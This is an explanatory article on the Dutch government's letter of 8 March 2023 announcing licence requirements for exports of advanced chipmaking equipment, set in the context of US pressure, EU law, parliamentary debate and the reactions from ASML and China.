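# Liesje Schreinemacher's letter of 8 March 2023 announcing Dutch export controls on chipmaking equipment

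## How the Dutch government came to plan new controls, 2019 to early 2023

On 8 March 2023 Liesje Schreinemacher, the Dutch Minister for Foreign Trade and Development Cooperation, sent the House of Representatives (the Tweede Kamer) a three-page letter announcing that the Netherlands would require export licences for more kinds of advanced chipmaking equipment. ASML, based in Veldhoven, had the most at stake of any company, since its machines print the circuits on most of the world's advanced chips. The United States had pressed the Dutch government for some years to keep such machines out of China. In the months before the letter, members of parliament tried repeatedly to find out what the cabinet planned but got few answers in public.

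Schreinemacher sent the letter because she bore final political responsibility for export controls on military goods and on dual-use goods, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. She explained this to a committee in December 2022, in a debate recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023). The ministries of Economic Affairs and Foreign Affairs also had a say in decisions on chip technology, as she had told members a month earlier in a debate recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Raad Algemene Zaken en Raad Buitenlandse Zaken* (2022).

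### The machines

A chip factory builds circuits in layers on a silicon wafer. In deposition, a machine lays a thin film on the wafer. In lithography, a machine uses light to project the circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating. Etching then removes material where the pattern leaves it exposed. The factory repeats this cycle many times. Lithography largely determines how small the parts of the circuit can be, and so how many fit on one chip.

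The smallest detail a lithography machine can print is proportional to the wavelength of its light divided by the numerical aperture of its lens, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The more advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, or millionths of a millimetre. A dry DUV machine has air between the lens and the wafer, which limits the aperture to about 0.93. An immersion DUV machine has a layer of water there, which bends light more than air does. This can raise the aperture to about 1.35 and make the finest printable detail nearly a third smaller. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines can print much finer detail because they use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so an EUV machine has to use mirrors in a vacuum, which is one reason it is so hard to build.

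A chipmaker without EUV can still make quite advanced chips. It splits one dense pattern over several immersion exposures, with extra deposition and etching in between, which adds cost and raises the risk of faults. This is why immersion DUV became contentious even though a better technique existed. Schreinemacher told the Tweede Kamer committee that people might once have thought a technology was good only for mature chips, but that in combination with other technologies it could produce high-grade ones.

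Few companies can supply these machines. ASML had a monopoly on EUV and 95 per cent of the world market for DUV, according to van der Lugt and van der Putten (2022), in *New US chip rules threaten European strategic autonomy*, an analysis for the Dutch magazine Clingendael Spectator. The Japanese company Nikon held the other 5 per cent. ASML sold DUV machines worth 5.4 billion euros in 2020, including almost 4 billion euros' worth of the advanced types, and used that income to fund research on the next generation. The Netherlands also has a large maker of deposition equipment, ASM International.

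### Licences and lists

The EU Dual-Use Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2021/821, sets common European rules for exporting dual-use goods. An exporter needs a licence to send an item on the regulation's main list, Annex I, out of the EU. Dutch officials can grant or refuse the licence, and they judge each application by the product's properties, what it could do, who will use it and where it is going. They want to prevent exports that would contribute to weapons of mass destruction, military use or human rights violations. Schreinemacher described this procedure in a letter of 1 December 2022, published as the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2022).

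Much of Annex I comes from lists agreed by international groups of states, which the EU copies into its regulation every year. The relevant group for chipmaking equipment is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members decide by consensus which arms and dual-use goods to control. Russia is a member, so consensus on new items became unlikely after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Schreinemacher told the Tweede Kamer committee in November 2022 that Russia belonged to three of the four export-control regimes that the Netherlands had joined, and that she expected little progress there on adding new technologies.

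Article 9 of the regulation allows a member state, acting on its own, to prohibit or require a licence for exports of items outside the common list on grounds of public security, as the law firm Mayer Brown explained in *Japan and the Netherlands Agree to New Restrictions on Exports* (2023). Schreinemacher told the Tweede Kamer committee that she regretted the lack of a common European list for such cases, since member states now all had different national ones.

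### Pressure from Washington, 2018 to 2022

The restrictions began with EUV machines. American officials lobbied the Dutch government in 2018 and 2019 to withdraw ASML's licences to export them to China, arguing that the most advanced chips could end up in advanced weapons. According to van der Lugt and van der Putten, Prime Minister Mark Rutte agreed after White House officials shared a classified intelligence report in July 2019. Reuters also dated the licence refusals to 2019 in *Netherlands won’t summarily agree to US export restrictions on China*. Mayer Brown dated the start of the restrictions to 2018, which fits the beginning of the lobbying better than the Dutch decision.

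In November 2022, Schreinemacher told the Tweede Kamer during its *Vragenuur* (question hour) that EUV was on the Wassenaar list through an agreement among many countries, not because of a bilateral deal with the United States. Her emphasis differed from the earlier account, but the two are compatible. ASML needs a licence to export an EUV machine because of the Wassenaar listing. The Dutch government decides whether to grant one for China, and the Americans had tried to influence that decision.

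On 18 December 2020 the cabinet adopted an additional framework for judging exports of semiconductor technology and informed the House in confidence the same day. The framework left the ordinary licensing procedure in place and added three strategic aims, concerning end use, dependence on others and technological leadership. The Dutch government was therefore already considering chip exports as a special case almost two years before the American rules of October 2022.

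The United States meanwhile turned its attention to DUV. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US advisory body, recommended that Washington coordinate with the Netherlands and Japan on a policy of normally refusing export licences for EUV and DUV machines. Chinese buyers had turned to DUV after losing access to EUV, and in the first quarter of 2022 their demand for DUV made up 34 per cent of ASML's sales, according to van der Lugt and van der Putten.

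Bloomberg reported on 5 July 2022 that the United States wanted ASML to stop selling DUV machines to China as well. On 16 September a member for Volt, a pro-European party, asked Schreinemacher whether the US Deputy Secretary of Commerce, Don Graves, had put that request to her on 1 June. In her reply of 8 November, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)* (2022), she acknowledged a conversation but neither confirmed nor denied the request, because the exact content was confidential. She confirmed regular talks with the United States about semiconductor technology, and she agreed with Volt that economic interests could lie behind a ban on DUV exports as well.

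By then the United States had acted on its own, announcing new rules on 7 October 2022. According to Schreinemacher's December letter, American companies could in principle no longer export very advanced chips or American chip technology to China, and "US persons", including citizens and residents, had to stop supporting advanced chip production there. The letter mentions AI only once, in this summary, as an example of what the restricted technology was for. The rules affected Dutch companies indirectly, through their American subsidiaries and staff.

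Whether the Netherlands should adopt similar rules depended partly on what they would cost. Van der Lugt and van der Putten argued that European companies would lose far more than American ones. The rules concentrated on lithography and deposition, where Europeans were strong, and left out etching, where Americans led. American firms had also found it easier in the past to obtain licences for China. By contrast, *Export Controls Give ASML and the Netherlands an Opportunity to Lead* (2022), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, held that ASML and ASM International could keep most of their Chinese sales even if the Dutch government copied the American controls. The gap between these estimates depends a good deal on which DUV machines count as advanced, a question on which ASML gave its own interpretation in March 2023.

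### Questions in the House, November and December 2022

Schreinemacher first spoke at length about the matter in an interview that the newspaper NRC published on 18 November 2022. She said that the Netherlands would not copy the American measures "one-to-one" and would make its own assessment. The South China Morning Post reported in *Dutch minister says can’t blindly follow US diktat on China chip export* that she also thought some Dutch controls were likely and that the government needed more time. The Dutch trade journalist van Gerven noted that no Dutch official had spoken out on the subject before, and that Schreinemacher had called the talks with Washington "intense".

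Volt's Marieke Koekkoek raised the interview at question time on 22 November. She feared that the United States would not reciprocate a Dutch "first step", and she wanted the government to negotiate as part of a European front. Schreinemacher answered that the Netherlands would base any new restriction on its own judgement about national security. She wanted European coordination, but she worried that if Dutch DUV technology became part of a joint European negotiation, other countries might bargain it away. Alexander Hammelburg of D66, a governing party, objected that he had to read about the minister's dilemma in NRC and said she should have written to the Tweede Kamer.

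The complaint came up again in committee the next day. Tom van der Lee of the opposition party GroenLinks asked by what date the cabinet would decide. Schreinemacher replied that there was no date and that the cabinet would take the time it needed. Van der Lee thought a confidential briefing was of little use to a member of parliament; she answered that members could use it to hold her to account. Mustafa Amhaouch of the Christian Democrats urged care over speed and pointed out that Japan supplied the same kind of machine, so a Dutch measure would mean little unless the Japanese position was known. Hammelburg, who had read that the talks had already lasted two years, asked for two letters if necessary, one confidential and one public. Schreinemacher promised to write, and she conceded in the Tweede Kamer that Dutch policy on exports to China, already restrictive, was shifting.

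Her letter of 1 December was public, but only members could read its confidential annex. The letter set out the framework of 2020 and the aims behind it. She had already listed those aims at question time, but she now disclosed that they came from a cabinet decision two years old. She wrote that the ordinary licensing criteria were inadequate for a technology found in everything from refrigerators to military equipment, and in which Dutch companies had a unique position. She added that how the government weighed the aims could change over time. She disclosed nothing about what other countries wanted. Officials briefed members in confidence on 8 December, and there is no public record of what the officials said.

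Four days later the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad reported an agreement to limit exports of chip technology to China. On 15 December Hammelburg and his party colleague Sjoerd Sjoerdsma asked whether the cabinet had consented and, if so, why the House had heard nothing. In the reply of 20 December, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Hammelburg en Sjoerdsma (beiden D66)* (2022), Schreinemacher and the foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, would not discuss talks with partner countries. They wrote that policy changes were not at issue "at this moment" and that they would inform the House if that changed. This was not a denial, since a government can agree on a direction with its partners before it changes any policy.

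ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, was sceptical in public. "ASML has already sacrificed," he told NRC that week, referring to the EUV restriction (Reuters, *Dutch chip equipment maker ASML's CEO questions U.S. export rules on China*, 2022).

Koekkoek made the best argument against controlling DUV in the Tweede Kamer committee debate of 21 December. She recalled that DUV machines had once been on the Wassenaar list and that, as she understood it, the United States had insisted on removing them in 2014. Most military applications ran on older chips that China could already make, she said, while AI and cloud computing needed the more advanced EUV technology. She asked what purpose it would serve to put DUV back on the list. Schreinemacher did not address the events of 2014. She replied that security mattered most and that the uses of a technology changed, so the government had to keep reassessing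 it. Amhaouch objected that companies could not know where they stood if the government judged every case afresh. Hammelburg wanted a fourth criterion, an analysis of the threat that a country such as China might pose in five, ten or twenty years. Schreinemacher believed that the three existing criteria covered this, but she promised the committee to look at it again with her colleagues.

### The reported agreement of January 2023

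In January Schreinemacher repeated on the television programme Buitenhof that the Netherlands would not summarily accept the American rules, though she called the concerns behind them justified. Reuters reported that she was consulting European and Asian allies. Rutte was due to meet President Joe Biden two days after the broadcast, according to Silicon UK's *Dutch Minister Queries Compliance Over US Chinese Export Controls* (2023).

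Dutch, Japanese and American officials then met in Washington for several days. On 27 January John Kirby, a spokesman for the US National Security Council, confirmed the talks but declined to comment on their outcome, according to Arab News Japan. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported an agreement under which the Netherlands would stop ASML from selling China at least some immersion DUV machines, and Japan would set similar limits for Nikon. Asked about the talks that day, Rutte said that on such a sensitive topic "we only communicate in a very limited way", and he doubted whether any result would be very visible. A Japanese government spokesman promised only "appropriate steps", as Reuters reported in *Japan, Netherlands to join U.S. in restricting chip equipment exports to China* (2023).

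The Associated Press also reported the deal, citing an unnamed source (Durbin and Madhani, 2023, *Biden’s huge computer chips campaign against China has won over the Dutch*). Several news organisations had now reported a deal, but none of the three governments had published its terms. ASML knew of the talks but not the details, according to Clarke's *Japan, Netherlands agree to help US limit exports to China*, and its shares fell by about 2.5 per cent on the Monday morning.

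A month later the Dutch government still would not give details. On 28 February, Mayer Brown cited a press source who attributed the silence to Dutch and Japanese fears of Chinese retaliation. The firm wrote that, for similar reasons, both countries would draft their own measures instead of adopting the American rules.

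## What the letter of 8 March 2023 said

Schreinemacher wrote the letter on behalf of herself and the foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra. It is number 384 in parliamentary file 22 054, which covers arms export policy. She informed members of parliament about national measures that were still in preparation. She did not ask for their approval, and the letter changed nothing for exporters.

### The reasons for new controls

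Schreinemacher told the Tweede Kamer that chips are of great strategic importance for future military and civilian uses, and that the Netherlands has an important role in the worldwide supply chain. Given technological developments and the "geopolitical context", the cabinet had concluded that it needed to extend the existing controls on chipmaking equipment to protect national and international security.

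She explained the technological part on the second page, writing that the equipment keeps getting more advanced, so exports that once seemed harmless can come to affect security, including those no rule yet covers. She had answered Koekkoek in much the same way in December. She wrote far less about geopolitics, and the only foreign development she described was the likely deadlock in the Wassenaar Arrangement. She cited no intelligence assessment and gave no example of a weapon containing chips made on Dutch machines. Members could not judge from the letter how serious the danger was or why the cabinet had reached its conclusion then and not a year earlier.

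Schreinemacher wrote that talks with "international partners" also showed that some specific national measures were necessary. She named no partner and mentioned no agreement, although her December letter to the Tweede Kamer had named the United States, Japan and South Korea among the countries with which the Netherlands discussed export controls. The March wording is equally consistent with the deal that news organisations had reported in January and with a decision that the cabinet had reached by itself and then discussed with its allies. Schreinemacher placed the talks after the government's own analysis, in keeping with her earlier position that the Netherlands would make its own assessment.

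### Three aims and a change of wording

Schreinemacher then turned to the framework the cabinet had adopted in 2020 and its three strategic aims. She referred members to her December letter for the description, but did not repeat that letter's wording exactly.

| | 1 December 2022 | 8 March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | National security | National and international security |
| End use | Keep Dutch goods out of undesirable end uses, such as military deployment or weapons of mass destruction | Unchanged |
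| Dependence | Prevent undesirable strategic dependencies | Prevent undesirable strategic dependencies in the long term |
| Leadership | Preserve Dutch technological leadership and Western standards | Preserve Dutch technological leadership |

She did not point out or explain the differences. Taken literally, the words "in the long term" narrow the aim on dependence, because it would no longer cover a temporary shortage. Without "Western standards", the aims no longer refer to any group of countries. The cabinet had informed the House of the framework in confidence in 2020, so outsiders cannot check which version is closer to the original.

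The two letters also connect the aims to licence decisions differently. In December Schreinemacher first described the ordinary procedure, in which officials assess the risk of undesirable end use, and then added the three aims for chip technology. In March she combined the two, so that officials would analyse the risk that an export endangered one or more of the aims. They would still look at the usual factors, including the product and its possible uses, the end user and the destination. Under this wording, officials could see a risk in a sale to an entirely civilian factory if the sale threatened the Dutch technological lead.

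It is less clear that EU law would allow a refusal on that ground alone. Article 9 of *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) permits national controls for reasons of public security or human rights, and does not mention industrial advantage. Article 15, as reproduced in Respectus' online copy of the regulation, *EU* (2024), is broader. It requires member states to weigh "all relevant considerations" in a licence decision, including foreign and security policy, the intended end use and the risk of diversion to someone else. Schreinemacher did not discuss this question, but she made security the starting point for all three aims, which suggests that she saw technological leadership as a security interest and not only a commercial one.

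She added that the cabinet did not regard export controls "in a vacuum". The Netherlands was also protecting chip technology by screening investments, mergers and takeovers, and through knowledge security measures, which aim to prevent the unwanted transfer of sensitive knowledge. To preserve its technological lead, it was working with other EU countries on the Chips Act, a European law to support the chip industry. This part of the letter repeated the December letter almost word for word and announced nothing new.

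### Which equipment the controls would cover

Schreinemacher described the scope of the measures in one paragraph. They would apply to "very specific technologies" in chip production, in which the Netherlands had a "unique and leading position". She gave the most advanced immersion DUV lithography and deposition as examples. She wrote that these technologies, combined with other advanced technologies made elsewhere, were crucial for making advanced chips.

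The letter introduced its examples with "such as", which implied that the list could include other equipment, as the final list did. In the Dutch sentence, "most advanced" clearly applies to immersion lithography but may or may not apply to deposition. "Unique" describes immersion DUV less well than EUV, because Nikon sold DUV machines too.

According to the letter, the cabinet had made its final choice carefully and as precisely as possible, or "surgically" (*chirurgisch*). It wanted to avoid needlessly disrupting supply chains and to take account of the international level playing field, meaning that Dutch companies should not be at an unfair disadvantage to foreign competitors. Schreinemacher wrote that the choice had been made but did not publish it, so nobody outside the government could yet judge how precise it was. ASML reported in its *Statement regarding additional export controls*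 (2023), issued the same day, that it had received no further information on the exact definition of "most advanced".

### What Schreinemacher left out

The letter does not mention China, the United States, Japan, ASML, ASM International or artificial intelligence. The only foreign state Schreinemacher named was Russia, as a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement that could block a Dutch proposal. Her December letter had named China and the United States and mentioned AI.

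A member of parliament later asked Schreinemacher why she had not named China, and she replied that Dutch export control policy was country-neutral (Eppink and Schreinemacher, 2023, *Vragen van het lid Eppink (JA21)*). The rules of such a policy single out no country, but officials still consider the destination when they assess an application. A Chinese buyer could therefore have a lower chance of receiving a machine than a buyer elsewhere.

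The lack of technical detail mattered more to companies. Schreinemacher named no machine models and gave no thresholds. A control list has to describe equipment by properties that an exporter and a customs officer can check, such as the wavelength of the light or the smallest detail a machine can print. "Most advanced" can't be checked in this way because it depends on which machines one compares and changes whenever a manufacturer brings out a new model. The order that followed in June set numerical limits for lithography machines, covering their resolution and how accurately they align one layer of a chip with another.

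Schreinemacher did not discuss existing orders, or spare parts and maintenance for machines already abroad. She also did not say how often the government expected to refuse a licence. Investors and customers had to guess the refusal rate, which strongly influences how a licence requirement affects trade.

### From Wassenaar to a national list

Most of the second half of the letter concerns the legal route for introducing the controls. Schreinemacher preferred to act with other countries, because controls work best when all suppliers apply them. The Netherlands would therefore submit proposals to the Wassenaar Arrangement. She could not disclose their content, since the proposals and the discussions are confidential.

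She wrote that if the members of Wassenaar accepted a proposal, the EU would "automatically" include it in Annex I of the Dual-Use Regulation. This simplifies the procedure a little. Article 17, in the copy published by Respectus, empowers the European Commission to amend Annex I in line with commitments that member states have accepted in the international regimes. The Commission must first consult experts from the member states and then adopt a legal act.

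As in November, Schreinemacher thought the proposals had little chance of reaching consensus because of Russia. The Dutch government later passed on a broader complaint from the Commission that some members outside the EU had vetoed changes in the export control regimes even when all 27 EU states supported them.

The cabinet would therefore set up a national control list, "parallel and complementary" to the Wassenaar proposals. The legal basis was Article 9 of the EU regulation, which the Netherlands had put into its own law through the Strategic Goods Decree. Article 4 of the decree (Dutch government, *Strategic Goods Decree*, 2024) lets the minister ban exports of items outside Annex I, or require a licence for them, by ministerial order. Schreinemacher chose the milder measure, a licence requirement for the goods, software and technology on the list. Because the decree already gave her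 the power, she did not need a new act of parliament. The order would be public, unlike the proposals to Wassenaar.

### What other EU countries could do

Once the Netherlands had adopted its list, it would inform the Commission and the other member states under Articles 9 and 10 of the regulation. Article 9 requires a member state to give notice without delay, state its precise reasons and describe the controlled items. The Commission must then publish the measure in the Official Journal, along with a compilation of all the national lists in force.

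After that, Schreinemacher wrote, other member states could "take over" the Dutch controls. Article 10 is narrower than this suggests, because it does not automatically apply the Dutch list across the EU. Under it, a company in Germany, for example, needs a German licence for a product on the Dutch list only if two conditions hold. The Commission must first have published the list, and the German authorities must have informed the company that the product is, or may be, intended for a use that raises concerns about public security or human rights.

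A purely Dutch control could also leave a gap. Goods can normally move freely between EU countries, so a company might send a machine from the Netherlands to another member state and export it from there. Article 11 partly addresses this by allowing a member state to require a licence for a transfer within the EU if three conditions hold: the company or the authorities know that the final destination is outside the EU, a direct export would need a licence, and nobody will process the item on the way. Schreinemacher did not mention this article in the letter.

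She had doubts about how many governments would follow the Dutch example, at least immediately. Only a few countries had this kind of equipment, so many member states had no direct reason to control it. The provision was also new, and no country had invoked it. The government had told the Tweede Kamer in 2021 that the new regulation would make it easier for member states to adopt one another's licence requirements, but none could have done so by March 2023, because Article 10 depends on a published list and the Commission had not published any. It issued the first compilation on 20 October 2023, with lists from the Netherlands and Spain, according to the University of Liège's *First EU autonomous controls on the export of dual-use items*. Finland was the only other contributor to the compilation that Lester (2026) describes in *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*.

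The Dutch government had been in close contact with the Commission and other member states to explain the measure and win support for it. Schreinemacher promised to continue these efforts in the coming months to embed the national list in Europe as well as possible. The cabinet had decided on a national measure and was now seeking European support, whereas Koekkoek had wanted the Netherlands to negotiate as part of a European front.

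### One machine before and after listing

Suppose a Dutch manufacturer sells an advanced immersion DUV machine to a chipmaker outside the EU. The machine is not listed in Annex I, but it will meet the description on the new national list.

Before the listing takes effect, the manufacturer can normally export the machine without a dual-use licence, after the usual customs formalities. Article 4 of the regulation makes an exception for certain dangerous uses, including weapons of mass destruction and military use in a country under an arms embargo. If the authorities tell the manufacturer that the machine may be intended for such a use, the manufacturer needs a licence even though the machine is not listed. If the manufacturer knows of such a use, it must tell the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. Unless the authorities or the manufacturer have such information about a particular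 sale, the government has no reason to examine the export in advance.

After the listing takes effect, the manufacturer needs permission for the same sale even if nobody suspects the buyer. Schreinemacher set out the application procedure in the order she signed in June, the Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), rather than in the letter. The manufacturer applies to Dutch customs and must give its own name and address, the machine's final destination, and the names and addresses of the recipient and the end user. Customs can also ask for the sales contract, technical specifications and a statement on the end use.

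Officials then assess the sale against the three aims. They might ask whether the buyer makes chips for an army, whether it could pass the machine on to someone else, and what it could produce with the machine and the equipment it already owns. The minister can grant the licence, with or without conditions, or refuse it. A licence for a single buyer is normally valid for up to two years. The minister can withdraw it earlier if the manufacturer gave false information or broke the conditions, or for reasons of foreign and security policy. If the Netherlands refuses a licence, it must notify the Commission and the other member states, whose authorities must take the refusal into account before deciding on an essentially identical sale.

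The manufacturer needs no export licence under the order if the chipmaker's factory is in Germany, because the machine stays inside the EU's customs territory. If the factory is in an allied country outside the EU, the manufacturer has to apply, even if officials see little risk. Officials may grant a licence for one buyer and refuse it for another in the same country. Under the EU regulation, sending software or technology electronically to a destination outside the EU also counts as an export, so the manufacturer may need a licence to email technical documents to a customer there.

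### The timetable

Schreinemacher wrote that the government was working closely with industry on the measures, and that companies needed to know exactly what to expect and have time to adapt their business processes. Amhaouch had made a similar point in December. With a published list, companies would know which products needed a licence, but they would still have to wait for a decision on each application.

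The letter's only deadline is in its last sentence, where Schreinemacher wrote that the cabinet aimed to publish the ministerial order in the Government Gazette "before the summer". She did not say when the order would take effect. It was published on 30 June 2023 and took effect on 1 September, so Dutch companies could still export the equipment it covered without the new licence for almost six months after the letter.

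## How ASML, the press, China and parliament responded, March to May 2023

ASML responded on the day Schreinemacher sent the letter, but had to guess at its scope because the government's cooperation with industry had not yet produced a definition of "most advanced". ASML took the term to mean the TWINSCAN NXT:2000i and later immersion systems, which it had called "critical immersion" at an investor event the previous November. Its earlier immersion machines would then not need a licence under the new controls. This interpretation proved right when the government published its limits in June.

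ASML expected no material effect on its financial outlook for 2023 or on the longer-term scenarios it had presented in November. It wrote that customers who mainly made older kinds of chips were well served by less advanced immersion machines, which it expected to keep selling freely. Its long-term scenarios were also based on worldwide demand and technology trends, without detailed assumptions about where the machines would go. On this reasoning, if a Chinese chipmaker could not buy a machine, a chipmaker elsewhere would need one to meet the same demand. That is plausible for a company with almost no competitors, as long as no Chinese manufacturer learns to build a comparable machine.

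The forecast also depended on how ASML expected the Dutch government to handle licence applications. The company did not describe that expectation, so investors could not check it. The forecast was much closer to the Center for a New American Security's view that ASML could keep most of its Chinese sales than to van der Lugt and van der Putten's warning of heavy European losses. It is also consistent with Wennink's complaint in December that ASML had "already sacrificed", because a company can lose sales in China and still meet its targets by selling the machines to other customers.

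### The first news reports

Journalists supplied the names that Schreinemacher had left out. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch slap further restrictions on chip technology exports* (2023) reported on 9 March that the letter did not mention China. It described the measure as a decision "to restrict ASML exports" and said the cabinet had apparently responded to American pressure. It also said Western countries feared that chips made with DUV machines might end up in military and advanced AI applications, though the concern about AI did not come from the letter.

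The foreign press reported the decision in the context of the conflict between Washington and Beijing. The BBC's *US-China chip war* compared the controls to the American rules and reported that they would cover ASML products. The South China Morning Post's *China protests over Dutch plan to cut chip access* said the Netherlands would be the first country to join the American drive to limit China's access to semiconductors. Schreinemacher had always maintained that the Netherlands made its own assessment. After years of American lobbying and the deal reported in January, journalists had good reason to doubt that this fully explained the decision, but they could not have proved otherwise from the letter.

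Some reports made the controls seem broader than they were. Agence France-Presse (AFP), in a report carried by the Malay Mail, wrote that the restrictions were said to target DUV lithography. Taken literally, that would include dry DUV and every immersion machine, but the letter covered only the most advanced immersion systems. AFP and DutchNews.nl also left out deposition, the other technology Schreinemacher had given as an example, so their readers learned that the plan would affect ASML but had no reason to think it might also affect ASM International.

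Calling the measure a "ban" was a more serious mistake, since Schreinemacher had announced a licence requirement. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China warns the Netherlands it will retaliate if chip curbs go ahead* attributed a "ban" to her, and Het Financieele Dagblad used the phrase "ASML boycott" in a headline. Refusing many licences could have a similar effect to a ban, but she had not announced that the government would do so.

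Several journalists also got the timetable wrong. At a Chinese government briefing on 9 March, a Reuters correspondent said that the Netherlands would "apply" the restrictions before the summer, and *Netherlands to restrict semiconductor exports to China*, in the trade publication EPP Europe, said that the measures would "come into effect before summer". Schreinemacher had promised only to publish the order by then. EPP Europe also quoted her as wanting oversight of the technology "with the greatest of speed", which may have encouraged the misreading. A Chinese buyer who relied on these reports would have expected the licence requirement by June, but it began in September. ASML correctly wrote that it would take time for the controls to be turned into legislation and take effect.

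### Beijing's protest

Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for the Chinese foreign ministry, took four questions about the Dutch controls at the briefing of 9 March. China disapproved of Dutch interference in normal trade between companies and had made formal diplomatic protests to the Netherlands, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on March 9, 2023* (2023). Mao directed most of her criticism at the United States, which she accused of stretching the concept of national security to deprive China of its "right to development" and of having "coerced or courted" other countries into restricting exports. She asked the Netherlands to respect market principles and "the spirit of contract".

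How openly she blamed Washington depends on the translation. AFP quoted her as accusing "a certain country" and explained that she apparently meant the United States, while the ministry's English transcript has "the US" in the same answer. AFP also quoted a remark about coercion "at the expense of the interests of its allies" that is missing from the transcript. Most likely, AFP and the ministry translated her Chinese separately, or the ministry edited its version. AFP's opening sentence has her blaming "the West" for bullying, but in both versions she complained about one country.

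The other three questions concerned technological leadership and dependence. NRC's reporter asked whether Mao understood the Dutch fear of losing a competitive edge by selling advanced machines to China. She replied that if the Netherlands was losing from normal trade, it should ask whether "a certain country" had presented it with a list of demands. She did not address the Dutch fear that Chinese companies might learn from the machines or catch up by using them.

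Bloomberg's reporter said Schreinemacher had told a Dutch newspaper that the Netherlands wanted to depend less on China while keeping good relations. The reporter for NOS, the Dutch public broadcaster, was struck by how bluntly she had linked the controls to dependence on China, and asked what repercussions to expect. Hammelburg had complained in November that she was more open with the press than with parliament, and she had been so again on this point.

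Mao answered that any dependence came from mutual need and businesses' market choices. She said it was understandable that countries wanted to keep their technological edge, but that they should do so through fair competition. Her only comment on repercussions was that China would protect its "lawful rights and interests".

She did not discuss military use in any of these answers. This was easier because one of the Dutch aims was to keep a technological lead. Schreinemacher counted that lead as a matter of national security, but a government that restricts exports to keep its lead can be accused of protecting an industry.

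### The ambassador's interview and the minister's reply

China's ambassador in The Hague, Tan Jian, went further in an interview that Het Financieele Dagblad published on 20 March. He would not speculate about countermeasures but said that "China won't just swallow this", as quoted in Bermingham's *Beijing envoy warns Dutch of retaliation for chip curbs*. DutchNews.nl's *Chinese ambassador to NL warns on export restrictions* (2023) also reports him saying that China would act to protect itself if the controls did damage, and would not stop at harsh words.

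Unlike Mao, Tan addressed the security argument. He called it a "fallacy" and an excuse for the United States to hold back Chinese high-tech industry. He said the equipment was "not very advanced" and was used to make memory chips that had nothing to do with the military. His description of the equipment is hard to reconcile with a plan limited to the most advanced immersion machines. Chipmakers use such machines for memory chips, but also for advanced processors. Neither government offered evidence about military use.

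Tan also dismissed the idea that the Netherlands might come to depend on China for chips. He said that mutual dependence was essential to trade and that China needed the Netherlands more than the Netherlands needed China. This was a fair description of 2023, at least for lithography, but the Dutch aim concerned long-term dependence, and a country that needs foreign machines today has good reason to build its own. Tan's warning that the Netherlands would weaken its own industry was a stronger argument. According to Table.Media's *Ambassador warns Netherlands against ASML restrictions* (2023), he said the country would put its leading position in chip technology at risk by cutting itself off from the world's largest market. DUV income helps pay for ASML's research, so a large loss of Chinese sales could harm the lead that the cabinet wanted to preserve, though ASML did not expect such a loss.

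The newspaper also asked about alleged thefts of ASML technology in China. Tan gave few details and referred to procedures and special courts for such cases.

On 23 March the Tweede Kamer's trade committee asked Schreinemacher to respond to the interview. In her reply of 21 April, *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking*, Schreinemacher (2023) wrote that the ambassador's statements were his own responsibility. She added that the cabinet valued "respectful and constructive" communication between countries and was raising its concerns in this case too. She also said the Netherlands was discussing the country-neutral measures with other countries, including China. In these talks Dutch officials explained the security considerations, the status of the decision and how the government hoped to avoid needlessly disrupting supply chains.

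She added that trade between the two countries was worth 73 billion euros in 2021, and that the Chinese market would remain an important source of income for Dutch companies. The Netherlands would therefore keep talking to China to explain its reasons and clear up misunderstandings. She did not say what the government would do if China carried out the threat, or answer Tan's claims that the machines had no military significance and that the controls broke international trade rules.

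### Parliament in March

Schreinemacher met the trade committee on 7 March, the evening before her letter. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023) records that none of the letters on the agenda was about chip exports, and that the members began with a long argument over a trade agreement with Mercosur, a group of South American countries. The debate continued in the plenary chamber the next morning. The Tweede Kamer's record of that sitting, *Informele Raad Buitenlandse Zaken Handel*, shows that nobody mentioned the planned export controls. Amhaouch, who had pressed the minister on chip exports in December, gave up his speaking time, and the sitting ended at 10.26.

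Officials also gave members of parliament a closed technical briefing on 8 March, according to *Vragen van het lid Van der Lee (GroenLinks) aan de Minister* (Van der Lee and Schreinemacher, 2023), an exchange about a former ASML employee who had misappropriated company information. As in December, members could not repeat in public everything they were told in confidence.

### Eppink's ten questions

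Derk Jan Eppink of JA21, a conservative opposition party, submitted ten written questions on 28 March. He asked for answers by 4 April because the House had planned a committee debate on China for 5 April. Schreinemacher answered on 11 April, too late for that debate, and said she had replied "as soon as possible".

He had first asked why the letter did not mention China, and was told that Dutch policy was country-neutral. That only partly explains the omission, since a minister can discuss a country without writing it into the law, as Schreinemacher had done in December.

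Eppink then asked whether machines could still reach China through intermediaries, and how Schreinemacher would prevent and check this. In one of her most concrete replies, she said officials considered the risk of diversion in every application and could refuse a licence if they had reasonable doubts (Eppink and Schreinemacher, 2023, *Vragen van het lid Eppink (JA21) aan de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel*). She said a buyer could not simply install such a machine somewhere else, because of its size, its complexity and the technical requirements for the site. Staff from the Netherlands would always have to adjust the machine and get it working, which also required export licences.

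This is a good answer for a complete lithography machine, which would be hard to move in secret and harder to run without the manufacturer. Schreinemacher did not say whether it applied equally to smaller equipment or spare parts. She also did not mention inspections after delivery, although Eppink had asked about checks. And the difficulty of moving a machine does not prevent its owner from selling the chips it makes to an army.

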